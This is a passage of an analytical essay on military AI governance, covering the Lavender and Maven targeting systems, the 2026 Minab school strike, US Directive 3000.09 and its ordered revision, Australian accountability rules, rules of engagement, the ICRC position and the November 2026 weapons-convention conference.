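Blycha and colleagues leave the use of their architecture in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They state that the commander and the legal officer must still judge distinction and proportionality, and that a weapon under their system would still need a legal review. The rescue drone is a good test of expiry and lost communications, but it never has to decide whether a person is a lawful target or how much civilian harm is excessive. A rule that keeps the drone 60 metres above the ground is far easier to write than a rule for either of those decisions.

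Nobody has shown that the full system works in the field. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without it, but they have not published results. They also say that their claims about preventing failures still need a formal specification and a description of the threats the system must withstand. It is also unclear how much delay the interlock adds to each act, and even half a second could matter when a drone is intercepting a missile.

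Some evidence supports the narrower idea of putting fixed rules around a model. Blycha and colleagues cite researchers at Flinders University in Australia who tested a layer of rules on four language models that gave public-sector advice. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. But the researchers tested only single answers and excluded systems that act over many steps or with much independence. A trial closer to the military proposal would fly a real drone behind a ridge, change its orders while it was out of contact, and measure how often its rules wrongly kept it flying or wrongly stopped it.

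## AI targeting systems inside a staff's decision process

Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System are decision support systems, which recommend targets while people decide whether to strike. A command encodes its decisions in the software's settings. A few people can choose these settings before the software recommends anyone as a target, and the settings then shape every later approval.

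### Four settings

Suppose a headquarters wants software to find enemy fighters in a city of a million adults. It has to choose at least four settings:

| Setting | What the headquarters decides | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Target definition | Whether "fighter" includes couriers, cooks or police officers | The examples from which the software learns |
| Listing score | How high a person must score to appear on the list | The length of the list and its share of mistakes |
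| Accepted civilian harm | How many bystanders a strike may endanger | Which strikes staff may plan |
| Approval | Who signs, and what they must check first | How many mistakes people can catch |

The listing score looks the most technical. In this invented example, the city has 30,000 fighters, and the software scores every adult from 1 to 100:

| Listing score | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Civilians' share of the list |
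|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 500 | 3% |
| 80 | 22,000 | 2,400 | 10% |
| 70 | 26,000 | 9,000 | 26% |

With a cutoff score of 80, staff could tell the commander that the list is 90 per cent accurate. If the commander then wants more targets and lowers the cutoff to 70, the same software adds 10,600 names, of which 6,600 belong to civilians. Like a weapons control status, the cutoff sets how certain the military must be before it attacks, but an engineer can change it without anyone announcing a new order.

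### Lavender

Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, described how Israel used such a list in Gaza. The account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Lavender gave people a score for how likely they were to be militants, and its targets included low-ranking members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* reported these figures for the first weeks of the war:

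- **List size:** up to 37,000 people, along with their homes.
- **Error rate:** about 10 per cent.
- **Review time:** about 20 seconds per target, mainly to check that the person was male.
- **Accepted civilian harm:** up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate was right, about 3,700 of those people did not belong on the list. Checking that a target is male would catch few of these mistakes. For example, if 10 of 100 names are wrong and one of those 10 is a woman's, the check removes her name and the reviewer approves the other 99, including the nine that are wrong.

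According to Abraham, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct, after which the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. A sample of that size can estimate the average error rate quite well, but only for the definition and score in use at the time. One officer said the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the definition was broader, the software also listed police officers and civil defence workers.

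The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this account. In a reply quoted in an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, the military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and described the magazine's figures as "baseless in fact".

Later reporting supports one of the figures. The order of 7 October 2023 that Ynetnews described also set a limit of 20 civilians per strike, but it covered strikes in general and does not show how officers used Lavender. The error rate and the 20-second figure still depend on the unnamed officers' testimony. The military's description of Lavender as a cross-referencing database does not settle the issue either, because someone has to decide which sources the database combines and what staff may do with a match.

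The Cove argues that the military has a problem whichever side is right about the exact figures. If +972 is right, the procedure for human approval was inadequate, and if the military is right, the procedure was adequate but its documentation cannot withstand independent review. Records of what each reviewer saw, and for how long, could resolve much of the dispute.

### One choice in place of many

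A 2021 book published under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Abraham identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. People do this work slowly and inconsistently. One analyst might list a police officer as a fighter while another would not, so whether the officer was killed could depend on who was on duty.

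But uneven judgments can also expose a disagreement. If two analysts treat police officers differently, one of them may ask a superior or a lawyer to decide. Once a few people have included police officers in the target definition, the software applies that choice to every case, and the conflicting results that would have prompted the question no longer appear. Reviewers can still object, but they would have to object to the definition, and their screen shows only a name and a score.

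A single setting is easier to correct than the habits of a hundred analysts. If lawyers persuade the commander to exclude police officers, engineers can change the definition and rebuild the list that day, though this cannot undo strikes already made from the earlier list. But a mistaken setting can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas an analyst's mistakes affect only the cases that analyst handles.

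### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

In the war that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They struck more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritize targets. Anthropic's language model Claude provided what the institute calls an additional reasoning layer.

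*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven also helped to choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes in a single program by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

The blogger msukhareva explains that the opening strikes used deliberate targeting, in which staff put a target on a list weeks or months in advance. Staff therefore had, at least in principle, more time to consider each target than the average of 86 seconds between strikes suggests. But a staff that has to prepare 1,000 targets can spend less time on each than a staff preparing 50.

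### The school in Minab

One target on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike, so there is no official account of Maven's part in it. In March, Michigan Public (2026), citing an official who was not authorised to speak publicly, reported that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. According to lawmakers, a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted a first version of the full report in April, and Central Command then held on to it (Egypt Independent). An official said the report was delayed because the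 failures went back years and involved several layers (KEYT).

On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect the findings to be released before the 3 November elections.

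Reporters have filled part of the gap, mostly with unnamed sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the school remained a target. US records classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The imagery they used was seven years old, according to the New York Times.

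Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

A further Bloomberg investigation, in September, cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarised the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes too far, since AI was one of several contributing causes and the Pentagon had released no conclusion.

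Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

Palantir's reply and the press reports could both be true, because Maven might have worked as its designers intended while processing an entry that had been wrong for years. Semafor's sources blamed human analysts for the error, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended while people struggled to keep up. But the warnings are also part of the design. If CNN's sources are right, somebody decided that old intelligence should trigger an alert that staff could dismiss, rather than block the strike until an analyst rechecked the intelligence.

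A block on targets with outdated imagery would have delayed strikes. If 400 of 1,000 planned targets had outdated imagery and each took an analyst two hours to check, 20 analysts working ten-hour shifts would need four days. A commander who wants surprise might not accept that delay, but could strike the other 600 targets first, or have analysts start with the unchecked targets near homes. Many buildings would still be there four days later, though missile launchers might not be. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

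### Several reviewers and one database

In msukhareva's account, analysts, commanders and legal advisers all review a target. They have different skills, but they start from the same database entry.

Suppose the entry lists a school as a naval facility. The analyst confirms that the coordinates match the entry. The lawyer correctly advises that an enemy naval facility is a military objective. The specialist who estimates civilian harm assumes that sailors use the building and reports a low figure. The commander then sees favourable answers to three different questions that all depend on the same wrong label. Adding another reviewer with the same file would not help, as with false data that reaches several launch officers.

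There was evidence against the entry besides the analyst's 2019 note. Semafor found public information showing a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

According to The Decoder, the military's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its replacement is years late. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and in the mid-2010s some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

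US doctrine includes a check on the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but commanders may choose whether to use it. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this process. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Software can process a target list faster than before, but somebody still has to recognize when an entry looks wrong. Shanahan said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades, and recalled struggling to fill its posts as early as 2017.

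### Bode's distributed agency

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that working with a machine changes how people decide. In Bode's account, agency, the capacity to make choices and act, is distributed between person and machine, and the balance depends on how they interact. Armed forces often treat the machine as a tool and assign each task to whichever of the two does it better, an approach that Bode says overlooks this change.

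For example, a system might rank 1,000 buildings by importance, and an analyst with time to review 200 starts at the top. The analyst makes real decisions about those 200, but the ranking determined which 200 to review. People also designed the ranking and labelled the data behind it, so Bode does not treat the machine's part as separate from human choices. Some working practices leave people more room to decide than others do.

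This explains why an approval at the end of the process can be what Bode calls "ornamental". One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over one's own judgment, which grows under pressure. In a 2025 analysis for the British think tank RUSI, summarised by The Cove, Peter Layton adds that AI gives more weight to what it can quantify and encourages people to act rather than wait.

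Bode's account is more useful for understanding the problem than for judging whether a particular system is acceptable, because it gives no measure of how much agency people retain. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject would be a poor measure, since either careless reviewers or good software could make it low. A better test would be to hide known mistakes among the recommendations. If a headquarters put 50 schools and clinics among 1,000 recommendations in an exercise and its reviewers rejected only five, the review would be catching 10 per cent of such mistakes. The public accounts of Lavender and Maven contain no such result.

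In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Bode argues that how states use these systems also shapes what they regard as sufficient human control. If several armies start treating a 20-second review as normal, the standard may fall even if no government proposes lowering it.

### The case for these systems

Speed is the best-supported benefit. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said it had cut the time needed to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot can avoid a missile battery if the warning arrives within three seconds, but half an hour may be too late. This evidence comes from commanders who use the systems, but a benefit of that size is plausible because much of the earlier delay came from people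 relaying messages.

AI can speed up targeting without making plans worse. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* (Feffer) reports that in a US Air Force targeting exercise in January, an AI system was over 100 times faster than people, and 97 per cent of its plans were tactically viable, compared with 48 per cent of theirs. But a viable plan can still aim at the wrong building. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions (Air Force Times). Those figures are more than two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so they provide little evidence of Maven's present accuracy.

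Fast targeting also does not guarantee success in war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

The argument that software makes targeting decisions more consistent and better recorded rests more on reasoning than on published tests. Software applies the same definition and limit at any hour, while tired officers may not. It can also record the score, the age of the imagery and the name of anyone who dismissed a warning. An investigator could then distinguish a bad setting from a bad individual decision, provided the military kept the version of the model that made the recommendation. A score of 80 may mean something different after engineers retrain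 the model, so a change of model can alter a command's decision even if nobody changes the limit. The Cove therefore recommends that Australia consider repeating its legal review when the model behind a targeting system changes.

Software could also have helped to prevent the Minab strike. It can do the tedious work of comparing old and new satellite images of every target on a list, and flag changes such as a new wall or entrance. Some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies. Such checks may be the strongest argument for AI in targeting, since a small staff can't thoroughly check 1,000 targets. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

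### Reviews that bring in new evidence

The Cove proposes procedures that a unit could adopt without waiting for new software. In its scenario, an ally's system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

The operator would read out the recommendation, its score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising a strike. A second officer would also have to approve if the risk was above a set level. The legal officer would ask five questions, starting with whether the unit's own evidence, independent of the AI, shows that the target is lawful.

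Asking for evidence that the system did not supply is more useful than requiring a second signature, because a second officer who reads the same screen adds no new information. A unit with 90 seconds to decide, however, can only consult evidence it already has. Unless the commander has decided beforehand that a lack of independent evidence means no strike, asking may only delay the approval by a few seconds.

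Another proposal is to flag recommendations that rely on suspect data. The flag would require more documentation and a later review but would not stop the strike. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, the US platform already gave warnings of that kind.

The later review would still help with the next strike. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine produced it. To learn from a mistake, staff have to find out who was in the building, trace the error to the database entry or setting that caused it, and correct that entry or setting before the software uses it again.

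## Government rules on who must approve autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies when officials decide whether to develop a weapon and, later, whether to give it to troops. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. According to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the directive, the January 2023 version was the first major update.

### Judgment, time and area

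The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not fix a level. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to steer it or press a switch. A captain who approves an Aegis doctrine statement before a raid could therefore satisfy the requirement.

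The wording is vague, but it mainly serves to let the officials who must approve most new autonomous weapons, whom the directive also names, decide what "appropriate" means for each one. They examine whether the design allows judgment, but a commander may still activate the finished weapon without much thought. A separate paragraph requires that commander to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

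The directive is more exact about time and area. Testing must give officials enough confidence that the weapon will complete an engagement within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. For example, a commander might send a munition to search a 10-kilometre square for radars for 30 minutes. If it finds a radar in the 29th minute that would take three minutes to reach, it must end the engagement unless it can get an operator's input by radio.

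A machine can easily check time limits and boundaries, but these limits leave out the commander's reasons for choosing them, as in the case of the bridge and the convoy. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include keeping clear of civilians, provided that someone enters that condition and a sensor can detect civilians.

### Three approvals, twice

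Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding:

| Post | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | yes | yes |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | yes | yes |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | yes | |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | | yes |

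This is a concurrence rule, but unlike missile crews, these officials must judge whether the weapon is a good idea, and they bring different knowledge to that judgment. The Pentagon's general counsel helps coordinate the legal review but is not one of the approvers.

If each person wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier, a weapon that deserves approval would get all six approvals only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). That overstates the obstacle, because officials can ask for changes and review the weapon again. The corresponding figure for a weapon that deserves refusal is a one-in-a-million chance of approval. This overstates the protection by far more, because two of the officials vote in both rounds and all of them rely on much the same test results.

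The officials approve a type of weapon for certain missions, places and targets, not individual strikes. A later version with changed algorithms or different targets must go through both rounds again if it differs "substantially" from what the officials approved. Whether a change is substantial is a matter of judgement, and programme staff who are in a hurry have a reason to call it small.

### What escapes the review

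Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

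The two defensive exemptions cover weapons that attack equipment rather than people, which would probably include many uses of Aegis and Patriot. The exemptions are reasonable because such weapons have protected crews for decades and have a limited job. But a weapon meant for missiles can hit an aircraft, as the F/A-18 shootdown showed. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing and design requirements, including clear feedback to operators about the weapon's status.

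The first exemption could be the widest. If a drone's software finds a truck and an operator taps "confirm", the operator has arguably selected the target, however briefly they looked. The same drone would need the full review if it also had a mode for attacking on its own after losing contact. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which presumably excludes targeting software such as Maven. Such software could therefore recommend 1,000 targets, and influence more killing than a single new munition would, without review by the three officials.

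The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", so that one person's decision replaces the agreement of three. The defence act for 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

It is hard to tell how much the rule has restrained anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report, published seven years after the first directive, which said that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons. The prospect of review may have deterred developers, or their weapons may have been exempt. Human Rights Watch also asked who decides whether a weapon needs review. The 2023 directive helps a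 little by requiring programmes to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, but it does not require them to publish these records.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

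The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. By that definition, a machine cannot be part of the chain, even if it passes instructions to other machines. The definition also describes a sequence of people, so it fits an order to attack better than a decision that three officials must agree on.

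The memorandum's sentence holding commanders accountable covers only the obligations in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not unlawful strikes abroad. This is narrower than the "clear lines of accountability" promised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It is also narrower than the Council on Foreign Relations' reading that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A different paragraph requires AI systems to be controllable and to operate within the law, but the memorandum never mentions "human judgment", the directive's central phrase. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do either with a drone that has lost its link, so a literal reading might be stricter than the current rule.

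A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to the deaths of civilians in countries that host US forces. After such an incident, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there. Gallego thinks this gives adversaries a motive to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon fielded too quickly. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time for adequate analysis, and asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory.

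The argument about bases is a good one because it gives even officials who care mainly about military power a reason to keep the reviews. However, the letter criticises a revision that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, and the memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The conflict depends on which reviews Hegseth considers unnecessary. Gallego also goes beyond the present directive by asking how the update will prevent friendly fire caused by decision support systems' recommendations.

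The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. As of early December no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the best available guide. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. By law he has to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, so some members may know more.

Outsiders also disagree about what to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. The definitions matter because whether a weapon is classed as "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" determines whether three officials review it or none do.

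### A command that buys and fights

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts as the military's 12th combatant command. Normally, the US Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip units, and combatant commanders use those units in operations under the president and the defence secretary. The new command would do some of both. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale".

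One officer could then be responsible for developing a drone, testing it and using it in battle. Special Operations Command is a precedent, since the directive already lists its commander alongside the heads of the services as someone who designs and tests weapons. The arrangement has clear advantages, because troops who find that a drone confuses tractors with missile launchers could tell an engineer in the same organisation and get a correction in days. But the officer who judges whether the drone is ready would also want to use it.

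That makes approval from outside the command more important, and Hegseth has announced no change to it. If the current directive stays in force, the command's new autonomous weapons will still need the two rounds of approval, which would slow the rapid adaptation Hegseth wants. If engineers released a new target-recognition model every two weeks and each one differed substantially from the last, senior officials would have to give 156 approvals a year for a single weapon (26 versions, two rounds, three approvals each), too many to review carefully. The update could let officials approve a range of changes in advance, with tests that each version must pass, or drop the requirement.

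It is less clear who would order attacks. The new command might supply drone units to regional commanders, who would direct them as they now direct ships and aircraft. If the new command ran its own operations, two commanders could have autonomous weapons in the same area under different orders, and somebody would have to decide whose limits applied.

The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Meanwhile, the lines of authority are getting shorter. In July Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). The two leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, report directly to Hegseth. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes their memo of 30 November,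 which includes a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could set up much of the command that way, though he cannot delegate powers that the law gives to someone else.

### Named officers in Australia

Australia's 2026 policy on military AI assigns an accountable officer to each AI function and requires a written record of every delegation. With an armed drone, for example, one officer might answer for the software that recognises vehicles and another for the software that ranks them as targets.

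If a named person were responsible for each function, investigators would know whom to question first after a mistake. Had this rule applied to the Patriot in 2003, someone would have been responsible for the overly broad missile criteria and might have checked them more carefully. The rule would have helped less with the failure to compare those criteria with the return route for aircraft, so someone also has to be accountable for how the functions work together.

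The US rule requires several officials to consent before a weapon exists. The Australian rule creates a record of who held which power once a weapon is in use, but does not require anyone to agree with the delegation. A government could adopt both, and the Australian rule has the advantage of also covering AI functions that are not weapons, such as recommending targets.

### Rules of engagement as regulation

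The US directive governs what the military builds and fields more closely than how it uses those systems in a particular operation. *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2024) proposes using rules of engagement to fill that gap. Existing international law has no specific guidance on military AI, and Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that rules of engagement suit this role because they are concrete yet flexible. They would be particularly useful for setting how people and machines work together and how much control people keep.

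A rule of this kind might let a unit use autonomous munitions against air defence radars inside a marked area until midnight, but only while an operator has a working link. The force commander could keep the power to approve wider use. Weapons control statuses would serve the same purpose more crudely, with three settings.

The practical case for such rules is strong because troops and lawyers already know how to write them, request changes and pass them down the chain of command. A headquarters can tighten a rule within an hour when refugees enter an area, which no treaty or procurement policy can do. A system like the Autonomy Under Law Architecture could also enforce some of the limits on board the weapon.

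However, rules of engagement have a serious weakness as the main instrument of regulation. The government they restrain also writes them, usually in secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a state has allowed its machines to attack people in cities. The rules are also issued too late to change a weapon's design. An order requiring an operator to supervise every attack is useless if engineers built the munition without a radio.

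### The Red Cross on judgment in context

The ICRC takes a stricter view in its position paper, first published in October 2025 and since updated. It argues that the law of armed conflict requires people to decide whether an attack is lawful in its particular circumstances. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack.

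Some of its examples show how little can be determined from sensor readings. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. The two may look identical from above. A white flag is also ambiguous, because France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. An engineer working for a coalition would have to choose one meaning or program a response that is acceptable under both.

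Among objects, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed can also be a lawful target, but a weapon searching for one could easily attack a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC also wants to limit how long a weapon may operate, over how large an area, and how many strikes it may make, and would permit its use only where civilians are absent. People would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

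Attackers must cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so they have to keep gathering information as far as is feasible. The ICRC therefore concludes that neither instructions issued before an attack nor technical features such as automatic deactivation are sufficient precautions on their own. This conflicts with Vestner's proposal to rely heavily on rules of engagement to apply the law to AI, because those rules are issued before an attack.

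Suppose a munition is allowed to attack radars until midnight, and a family shelters beside a radar at ten o'clock. An attack on that radar can comply with the rule even though a commander with current information would have had to stop it. The ICRC adds that commanders are not excused because they chose a weapon too fast or too isolated to stop. If another feasible weapon would have let a person intervene, the law may require the commander to use it.

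The ICRC's position also depends on decisions made in advance. It treats an autonomous attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, because without a human, no legal assessment can take place between activation and the strike. Its proposed limits on targets, area and duration are also set beforehand. Both sides therefore accept fixed limits, which makes their disagreement narrower than it looks. The ICRC denies that staying within those limits makes an attack lawful, and insists on a fresh judgment at activation and the ability to stop the attack.

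Vestner's approach can accommodate much of this if the rules require a working link, recent imagery and a named supervisor, but it can't accommodate a general order that lets troops launch such weapons for weeks without anyone reconsidering the situation. On that point the ICRC has the better legal argument, since the duty to cancel an attack would mean little if an old order could satisfy it. But what counts as "feasible" is open to dispute when an enemy is jamming every link. The ICRC also acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law already contains, which is one reason it wants a treaty.

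### The review conference of November 2026

The ICRC (2026) asked states to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons at the November review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group had worked since 2023 under a mandate to "further consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025), and it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026).

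JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty and that the expert group will instead "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument is binding.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but the sequence is informative whatever one thinks of the outcome:

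| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or, as an alternative, "consider and formulate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Even if each state independently had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, there would be a 72 per cent chance of at least one objection. In this case the objections were predictable. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers these weapons. Russia's chief delegate reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations", so the other delegations tried to find a word that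 the delegate had the authority to accept.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. JURIST describes that count as including states that are merely open to negotiating. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", and it does move the group from considering elements of an instrument to drafting one. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations.

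Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. Most states did this with anti-personnel mines, banning them by a separate treaty in 1997 after deciding that the convention's restrictions were too weak. A majority could do the same for autonomous weapons without waiting for Russia or the United States, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

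## Keeping responsibility with the people who decide together

Engineers, officials, a commander and an operator may all approve an autonomous weapon before it is used in battle. If it wrongly kills people, each of them can say that somebody else made the fatal choice. Some philosophers and lawyers want to prevent this by changing the organisation around the weapon so that everyone involved has a definite duty and a real chance to refuse.

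### Joint action

The philosopher Miller (2025) begins with an ordinary drone strike. A soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is burying a bomb. A drone sends back close-up video, analysts conclude that the soldier is right, the commander orders an attack and the operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action. Each person intentionally does one part, believing that the parts together will achieve their shared end of killing the man if and only if they know that he is laying a bomb. The operator would not fire without the analysts' conclusion, and the analysts would not send it unless they expected someone to act on it.

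In Miller's view, responsibility for a joint action belongs to individuals. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the resulting death. An analyst can't escape responsibility by saying they only studied pictures, nor can the operator by pointing to the order.

A machine cannot share this responsibility. It can cause a death, as a volcano can, but it cannot act for a moral reason or share a goal with anyone. If robots replaced the analyst and the operator, each would only carry out its own programmed task. If engineers tried to copy the human arrangement by programming each robot to fire only after the other had fired, neither would ever fire.

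An army's rules may hold only the commander to account for the strike, even though the analysts and the operator share moral responsibility for it. Miller wants armies to redesign posts so that official duties match moral ones more closely. For example, an army could require analysts to reach their own conclusion whatever the software recommends, and discipline those who don't. Redesigning a post can also create moral responsibility where there was none, because a person who accepts a post takes on its duties.

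### An attack on a police checkpoint

Suppose a drone is sent to attack enemy soldiers at a road junction between 14:00 and 16:00 and kills six police officers running a checkpoint there. Police officers are normally civilians under the law of armed conflict. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) uses a similar case, in which a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The details below are invented.

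| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the manufacturer | In tests, the software took one police officer in five for a soldier | Warn the army |
| The engineer's manager | Had read the test results | Delay delivery or add a warning to the manual |
| Intelligence analyst | The soldiers had left that morning and police had taken over | Withdraw the target |
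| Commander | Neither fact, and did not ask about the software's weaknesses | Ask, or choose another weapon |
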